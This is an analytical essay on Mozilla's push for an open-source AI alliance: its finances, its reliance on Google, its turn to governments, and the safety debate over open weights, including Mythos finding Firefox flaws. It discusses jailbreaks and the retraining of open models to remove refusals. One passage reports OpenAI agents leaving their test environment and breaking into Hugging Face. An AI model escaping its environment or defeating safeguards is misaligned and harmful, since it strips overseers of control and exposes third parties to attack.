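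The $130 million has to cover AI features in Mozilla's own products, developer tools, investments in startups, grants, fellowships and community programmes, so only part of it can go to allies. Mozilla doesn't break it down further, but the salaries of its own engineers presumably account for a large part. The Foundation's record gives some idea of what outsiders might receive. Mozilla has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020, or roughly $20 million a year, and only some of that went to AI.

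Mozilla Ventures is small too. It started in 2022 with $35 million and was looking for more capital in January, according to Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026). If the first fund had paid for all of the more than 50 investments, each company would have received less than $700,000 on average. That would pay a few engineers for a year but would not cover training a large model. At the price assumed earlier, the chip time for Meta's Llama 3.1 alone would have cost nearly twice the whole fund.

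The fund made ten new investments in 2025, including Oumi, Koodos, Roseman, Jozu and Union, which Mozilla describes as focused on open and trustworthy AI. According to the strategy, the fund's portfolio had "10+" open source AI companies in June 2025, so a large part of the money has gone to other kinds of responsible technology. Mozilla expects each fund to take 10 to 12 years to pay back into the reserves, so profits from the first one are unlikely to finance much before the 2030s.

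Mozilla's rivals have far more money. By January 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, according to PitchBook figures that Storyboard18 cites. Together, that was 64 times Mozilla's reserves. In February alone, Anthropic announced another $30 billion in funding and OpenAI another $110 billion.

Mozilla says it isn't trying to match them. It hopes modest early funding will help many other companies grow. It also has some freedom that a startup lacks, because it has no debt and no outside shareholders expecting a return. This approach is a reasonable way to pay for developer tools, open standards and datasets, but it won't cover models or data centres, so the alliance needs someone else to supply those.

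### Google's payments

Search companies pay browser makers to be the default search engine in the address bar. In its June 2025 strategy, Mozilla said about 85% of its revenue depended on search, and a few pages later it gave the figure as 80% for the whole portfolio. Most of this search revenue comes from Google. Eric Muhlheim, the Mozilla Corporation's chief financial officer, testified in 2025 that the Google deal supplied about 85% of Firefox's revenue.

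The 85% figure implies that search brings in between $510 million and $560 million a year. The lower estimate follows if the $90 million from sources other than search is the remaining 15%, and the higher one is 85% of Firefox's 2024 income.

Meeting the 2028 target would not greatly reduce Mozilla's reliance on search. If non-search revenue reached $156 million and search revenue stayed at $510 million, search would still supply about 77% of the total. Growing at 20% a year, non-search revenue would take until about 2035 to reach $510 million.

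If Mozilla lost the search money, it would have $90 million of other revenue to cover $650 million of spending. It would be short by $560 million a year, and its reserves would last two and a half years before counting investment returns. In practice, Mozilla would cut its spending, and another search company would probably pay something to be the default. But the AI work would be an obvious place to cut, because much of it earns little.

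A US court could still end Google's payments to Mozilla. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive deals with distributors, including Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, according to Economic Liberties' *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. In September 2025, he restricted exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to ban payments for default placement.

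Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government and its allies asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

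Mozilla sided with Google on the payments. In an August brief, it warned that banning them could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (quoted in MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026). A browser engine is the code that turns a web page's instructions into what appears on the screen, and Firefox's is one of the very few that neither Google nor Apple controls.

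### Can Google's customer lead a rebellion?

People who want stronger action against Google think these payments are the problem. Tara Pincock of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, wrote a brief arguing that the ruling lets Google "keep writing the same checks that built it". The institute's *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* points out that most users never change the default search engine. On this view, Mozilla depends on income from the arrangement that keeps Google's rivals small.

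Google has also found Mozilla useful. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice-president for regulatory affairs, complains that the judge discounted "compelling testimony" from Apple and Mozilla that they feature Google because it gives their users the best search.

Mozilla replies that a ban would hurt the wrong company. Google would keep Chrome, while people would lose a browser that takes privacy seriously and large technology companies would gain power over the internet, according to TechCentral.ie's (2026) account of the brief. This is a strong argument about browsers, because Chrome already has about two-thirds of desktop browsing and losing Firefox would leave even less outside the control of Google, Apple and Microsoft.

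Mozilla didn't side with Google on everything, either. MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that the judge's remedies "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct". Google is appealing the decision and has asked the court to pause some of those remedies.

There is no sign that Google tells Mozilla what to do about AI. Firefox offers Google's Gemini alongside competing chatbots, and Krikorian criticises the big AI companies freely. But Mozilla's reliance on Google's payments limits which policies it can support. Google is one of the leading AI developers, and Judge Mehta's order already limits its power to demand exclusive distribution for its AI products as well as for search. An alliance against concentrated AI might want regulators to ban Google from paying for default positions. Mozilla, the alliance's best-known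 member, has just told a court that banning these payments for search could drive it out of the browser market.

Mozilla's other difficulty is that AI may shrink the income that pays for its AI work. Mozilla wrote in the strategy that "Search is collapsing as people turn to generative AI" and predicted a sharp fall in search advertising. Those claims look premature, since Krikorian said a year later that Google's search traffic had taken a dent but had not fallen. Still, a shift from search to AI matters for Smart Window, because Mozilla may earn money when a Firefox user searches with Google but probably earns nothing when she asks the browser's assistant, and somebody has to pay for the computing.

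### The turn to middle powers

Governments could bring the alliance money that neither Mozilla nor its startups have. They hardly appeared in the January version, except that policymakers were among the people Mozilla invited to join. By the end of June, Surman was writing in Fortune that the future he wants "can only be built by a middle-power, open-source coalition". Middle powers are countries such as Canada that have considerable resources but can't set the terms of the AI industry as the United States and China can.

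Surman's examples differ in how far they have gone:

- **Canada** has published a national AI strategy that gives priority to open source. Surman also borrows the idea of middle powers acting on shared values from a speech by its prime minister, Mark Carney, at Davos.
- **The European Union** has promised to support open source alternatives throughout the AI stack, back startups and write purchasing guidelines that favour open source.
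- **The United Kingdom** has announced an Open Source Builder's Fund.
- **Germany and Japan** are looking at ways to include open source in their national strategies.

The idea had been in Mozilla's strategy for a year. The strategy's third pillar is based on the belief that governments and public interest groups will have to pool their resources, and it suggests that they share computing power. In 2026, Surman changed the idea by giving governments the leading role, after the suspension of Anthropic's models had shown their officials how quickly Washington could cut off a foreign customer.

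Purchasing rules may be the most useful part. Suppose a health ministry buys assistants for 500 clinics and requires that each clinic be able to replace the model without replacing the rest of the system. Suppliers would then have a reason to agree on how the parts connect, and companies such as Jozu and Trail could sell without persuading clinics one at a time. A startup with $700,000 from Mozilla Ventures would gain more from one such contract than from another investment of the same size.

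Surman supports the economic case with research that values open source technology at $8.8 trillion and estimates that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist. The research covers software in general, so it doesn't show that a government would save as much by choosing an open AI model.

He also writes that open models grew from 1 or 2% of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with their share of about a fifth there between May and September 2025. Whatever the exact share, Chinese companies supply much of the open AI people use, which is awkward for Surman, who wants AI that reflects voices "outside Silicon Valley and China's AI labs". A middle-power coalition can adopt Chinese weights, accept weaker models from companies such as Mistral, or pay to train its own. Training its own would fit his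 aims best, but it would cost far more than any programme he lists is likely to provide at first.

The members' interests may also conflict. Each government wants control for itself, which gives it a reason to fund a domestic company, possibly a closed one, before a shared project. Pooled computing would also leave members somewhat dependent on one another. A French hospital that runs its assistant on Canadian machines still depends on a foreign government, even if a friendlier one. Surman names no agreement that would bind the countries to share anything. So far, Mozilla's practical steps toward the alliance are its project with Mila in Montréal and its partnership with Mistral in Paris.

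### Beating the big AI companies or living beside them

Mozilla's leaders have described two different goals. In its June 2025 strategy, Mozilla wants open source AI that "eventually wins against 'Big AI' players", and in its annual report it again says open source AI needs to win in the market. Surman told CNBC that the alliance would take on something "that threatens us". But Krikorian told Tech Policy Press in June 2026 that he wants Anthropic and OpenAI to exist and work at the frontier, while ordinary use moves to open systems.

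The January post falls between the two. Krikorian compares the big platforms to AOL, which lost, but he also writes that open alternatives have to exist because "that keeps everyone honest", which a competitor can do without defeating anyone. Mozilla makes a similar claim about its own past in the annual report, crediting its victory to the ecosystem it created and denying that it became "a significant player in the browser market". Firefox once had almost a third of desktop use, so the denial is odd, and it contradicts Krikorian's account of Firefox cutting into Internet Explorer's share. But it suits an organisation that now has about 3% of browsing and wants influence beyond its size.

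Coexistence is closer to what Mozilla does, since its browser and developer tools work with closed models. Mozilla could also plausibly help achieve it with $130 million a year. Open models already do much ordinary work well enough, and better tools could lead people to use them for more of it.

The drawback is that the frontier companies would keep the highest-paying customers, and therefore the money to train the next generation of models, while open developers would be left with the cheaper work. People who joined to break the power of the big AI companies might not consider that a win. Surman could reply that a clinic is better off if it can leave its supplier, even if the supplier stays rich, and that may be enough for most members of the alliance.

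A founder who hears Surman talk of rebellion might conclude that she shouldn't build her product on Claude, but Krikorian's advice would let her start with Claude and switch later.

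## Does wider ownership of AI make it less safe?

Publishing a model's weights creates a risk that a closed service doesn't have, because the developer can't take the model back or see what people do with it. For the most serious dangers, such as large attacks on computer networks, the extra risk seems to have been modest so far, mainly because open models have trailed closed ones, but it grows as open models catch up. Krikorian's January post doesn't discuss misuse, but he addressed it a few months later, after Anthropic's Mythos had found hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

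### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Suppose a criminal wants to send the clinic's patients thousands of convincing messages asking for their bank details. The developer of a closed model has several chances to stop him, and most of them disappear if he can download the model.

| Protection | Closed model through an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The criminal has to trick the model | He can also retrain it so that it stops refusing |
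| Filtering requests and answers | The developer runs the filters | He leaves them out |
| Watching for abuse | The developer can notice a pattern and close his account | Nobody is watching |
| Repairing a weakness | The developer updates the model for everyone | He keeps the old copy |

Developers who keep their models closed give much the same reasons, according to *Beyond Release* (2025). They can't monitor a model that people download, and they have less power to intervene. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (March 2026) criticises Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this point. Nearly all the defences he had proposed against dangerous uses of AI assume that bad actors won't have the model weights.

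In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) replies that the power to revoke access is "in the API contract", so it affects only a company's own customers, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". But some of them have been customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed, closed the accounts and warned victims, which it couldn't have done if the group had been running a downloaded model.

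Krikorian makes a stronger argument when he says that open models have no single off switch. Hugging Face already hosts two million of them, and most of the companies that publish the strongest ones are outside US jurisdiction. An American ban would do little about models already released, though it could make future ones harder to get.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing unit, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common way around safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. DeepSeek could have trained its model to refuse more often, so publishing the weights didn't cause that gap, but it does prevent DeepSeek from correcting the copies that people have downloaded.

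OpenAI tested more directly how much risk open weights add when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of open models already available. OpenAI had an interest in finding little added risk. The result also applies to a model well behind the frontier, so it offers little reassurance about an open model as strong as Mythos.

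Some misuse doesn't need a strong model, so open models being months behind doesn't prevent it. Artifacts' *Open it up* notes that Hugging Face hosts tools that make fake nude pictures of women, and sometimes of children, without users having to bypass a safeguard.

The cost of running the largest open models gives some protection against misuse. Renting enough chips for Kimi K3 costs about $36,000 a month, so most people use it through a hosting firm, which can watch for abuse much as OpenAI does. But a government's hackers could easily pay that, and the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B runs on one graphics card.

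Developers may also be able to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. The programmer antirez, citing Amodei, suggests training open models on text that omits certain branches of science. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this on a small model in 2025, and the model largely resisted their attempts to teach it the missing biology. The method is less suited to preventing hacking, because fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

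### Mozilla's safety case for openness

Mozilla has argued since 2023 that openness makes AI safer. That October, Surman helped draft an open letter with Camille François of Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and Ayah Bdeir. More than 1,800 people signed the letter, whose message the institute's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) sums up as "openness isn't the poison; it's the antidote". In July 2026 Mozilla also signed a letter warning Washington not to restrict open models too heavily. Other signatories included Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run these models.

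Outsiders can check an open model, which is part of the case for openness. They can test it as often as they like, on a copy that doesn't change, and publish results that the developer might have kept quiet. Maier and colleagues, for example, measured how often ten open-weight models recommended sponsored flights. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma agree that openness allows independent oversight, but add that technology giants can use it to entrench themselves and adversaries can use it to save years of work and billions of dollars.

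Mozilla also argues that a world with many AI systems is less fragile than one with a few. The best example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Columbia IGP, Hugging Face couldn't work out the extent of the intrusion or contain it with closed American models, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The closed models' safeguards may well have prevented them from helping, since questions about an attack look much the same whether they come from the victim or the attacker.

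The intruders were also a closed developer's own agents. Keeping a model's weights private protects the public from outsiders who would misuse the model, but not from mistakes by the company that runs it.

Systems with different owners aren't always independent, though. If a thousand clinics run Qwen 3.8 27B, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, and each clinic has to install the fix itself. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable for every customer at once.

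Krikorian also argues that closed control is itself dangerous, citing the government's suspension of Fable and Mythos as his example. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he calls the decision to shut off access "a single point of failure", because a few officials could in one evening disable a system that millions of people relied on. He wants any such order to meet a published threshold, come with written reasons, and be open to challenge and independent checks.

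### 271 flaws in Firefox

Mythos is a good test of these arguments because it is a closed model that made an open source program safer. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that an early version of Mythos had found. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The severity ratings come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*:

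| Severity | Bugs | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | Normal use, such as opening a web page, could trigger the bug |
| Moderate | 80 | As serious, but the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps |
| Low | 11 | A nuisance that is far from harming anyone, such as a safe crash |

A single one of the 180 high-severity bugs usually wouldn't be enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs each site's code in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few powers, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get out. Mozilla also rates bugs without building a working attack to confirm each rating, by looking for certain kinds of memory error and assuming that someone could exploit them with enough effort.

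Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found some of the rest by older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual input until it breaks. Waterfox's developer therefore overstated the role of language models when he credited them with finding all 423.

It is hard to say how much of the jump was due to Mythos. In February the Firefox team had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to scan nearly 6,000 files. The scan produced 112 reports, 22 of them security bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mythos found twelve times as many security bugs, but by then Mozilla had built its own harness, which made the model write and run a test to prove each suspected bug. Mozilla credits both the improved models and the harness.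 It also says that an elite human researcher could have found all of these bugs, though surely not as quickly.

Like OpenClaw's users, the Firefox team owned the harness and rented the model. The team says swapping in a different model is trivial once the harness and the steps around it are in place. But the improvement in security came from a model that Mozilla couldn't download and most other software projects couldn't use.

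### Who should get Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open source security organisations.

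Anthropic limited access because skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. It expects defenders to gain more from powerful models in the long run. But it thought attackers could gain more in the short term if companies released such models carelessly, according to a passage quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. Limiting access gave defenders time to repair important software first. Anthropic also wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers and test them on a less risky model. Willison found the risks credible and called the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

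Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

The developer Ronacher writes that Anthropic has "every financial incentive" to restrict what people do with its models and presents those restrictions as safety measures, though he accepts that some may be defensible. Krikorian hints at a similar suspicion, observing that the loudest safety arguments arrived as models became cheap. A financial motive doesn't show that a safety argument is wrong, and Mozilla, which promotes open AI, has a stake too.

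Krikorian accepts that the danger is real. He told Tech Policy Press that a kind of balance had protected the internet, because writing software was hard and so was finding its bugs. AI has made both easy, while a handful of people still maintain the code everyone depends on. In a talk, *The End of the Internet As We Know It*, he said that FFmpeg, which processes video in every browser, has about three maintainers. cURL, which fetches data from the internet and is even on his son's PlayStation, has one.

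He therefore wants more defenders to have tools like Mythos, and wants the companies that use open source software to contribute money or engineers' time. He told Tech Policy Press that access should go to "the right people under the right measures", and in his talk he praised Anthropic for trying to give some defenders a head start. His position is closer to Anthropic's than the argument over open and closed models suggests. antirez makes a stronger complaint, that restrictions stop maintainers outside the programme from finding all the bugs they could, while people with bad intentions keep looking for them.

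The figures Krikorian cites support the second half of his proposal, help for maintainers, better than the first half, access. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open source projects, and the projects had patched 97, or 6%. Even if all 97 patches came in the seven weeks after the April announcement, that is about 14 a week, and the other 1,499 would take about two years. The pace should rise as maintainers work through the most recent reports, but finding flaws was clearly no longer the main difficulty. Access without help would mostly give tired volunteers more flaws to fix. Anthropic's $4 million comes to about $14,000 per project, which Krikorian described as both a lot of money and "pennies".

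### Did small open models find the same flaws?

Restricting Mythos would achieve little if cheap open models could do what it did. Fort came close to saying so in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days of Anthropic's announcement. He works for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws. He took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, both in free operating systems, and gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

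All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The flaw in OpenBSD was subtler. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained it partially.

However, Fort had already done much of the searching by picking the right few lines out of an entire operating system, a limit he acknowledges. He also ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only gpt-oss-120b correctly classified it as safe every time, while three of the others reported a flaw every time.

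False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a model checks 10,000 pieces of code, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. If it caught all 20 but also flagged a tenth of the sound ones, cURL's single maintainer would have to read 1,018 reports, and 98% of them would be wrong.

Later tests gave mixed results:

- Semgrep, another security company, gave open and closed models tools and pointed them at the right files. None found either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*
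- AISLE's *System Over Model* describes scanning an entire codebase without telling the model where to look. Small models found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, but AISLE didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD one.
- Mythos itself found only one minor flaw in cURL, where other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more. cURL is unusually well checked and does far less than a browser.

None of AISLE's experiments had the models build a working attack, which is where Mythos seems to have been furthest ahead. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, Mythos reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Krikorian prefers a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos completed a simulated attack in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten tries are too few to separate the models. GPT-5.5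 is also closed, so the result shows only that a second American company had similar abilities.

The evidence suggests that open models could recognise some of the same flaws as Mythos once someone had narrowed the search. That is useful to defenders, who often need only to find and patch a flaw, not to build an attack. But it doesn't show that an open model could have replaced Mythos at Firefox.

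### Where the August framework puts safeguards

Krikorian thinks the debate focuses too much on the model and too little on the software around it. Two developers can take the same open model, he writes, and build different software around it, one for a scam-call operation and the other for a nurse-advice line.

*Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, the framework that Surman presented in August 2026, sets out this idea more carefully. François, Surman and the AI scientist Yann LeCun wrote it with colleagues from organisations including the Open Source Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology. It grew out of a meeting of more than 40 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia held in February 2024, and the journal *Communications of the ACM* published it.

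An earlier version, Basdevant, François and colleagues' *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights. The wider AI system also includes the computers that run the model and the product built on it, such as a chat window or a filter. Documentation, licences and safeguards can apply to any of these parts.

Basdevant and colleagues place safety measures in the system more than in the model, because a model usually lacks the context needed to judge a request. If someone asks for a polite letter requesting a patient's date of birth, the request doesn't show whether a clinic or a fraudster will send it. The clinic can limit who uses its assistant, check outgoing messages and keep a log. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is for this kind of work.

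This is good advice for the clinic, but it doesn't answer the objection about misuse. The person who downloads the weights also builds the system, and a fraudster will leave out the filter and the log. Protection then has to come from elsewhere, such as a bank that delays a suspicious transfer. A speaker on Lawfare's podcast questions the assumption that restricting models is the main defence against the worst risks. He has a point about fraud, but an equally effective outside defence against a biological weapon is harder to name.

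The framework also deliberately sets no correct level of openness. A regulator can use it to describe what a company plans to release, but still has to decide whether the release is too dangerous.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about power

Researchers could settle some of the disagreement by measuring how much more attackers achieve with an open model than with the closed models and other tools they already have, and how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lag of about six months gives the closed companies time to warn everyone and prepare. Krikorian puts the lag at "a couple of months" in his talk, but evaluators estimate six to seven months in cybersecurity. On the evaluators' estimate, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was due around October or November 2026, so the time that Anthropic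 gained may already have run out.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier describes open source developers rushing to build harnesses that could steer other models towards Mythos's abilities, work that doesn't require a data centre. Krikorian welcomes better harnesses because they make open models more useful. But because harnesses can add to what a model can do, one that tests as safe on the day of its release may not stay safe for long.

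People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about who should decide. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* favours openness for advanced models where developers and governments can manage the risks, but someone has to judge whether they can. An official might refuse to allow openness too often, and a company might refuse whenever openness would cost it money. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a conflict between security hawks, who fear what AI will let the state's enemies do, and people who are just as alarmed by government control of the technology.

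Krikorian belongs mostly with the second group, but his proposal for clear rules on switching off a powerful model is hard to apply to open models. Such rules can work for Mythos because Anthropic controls access to it. Once people have downloaded an equally powerful open model, nobody can enforce an order to switch it off, however fair the procedure. Any review would have to happen before release, and the companies that publish most of the strongest open models answer to the Chinese government.
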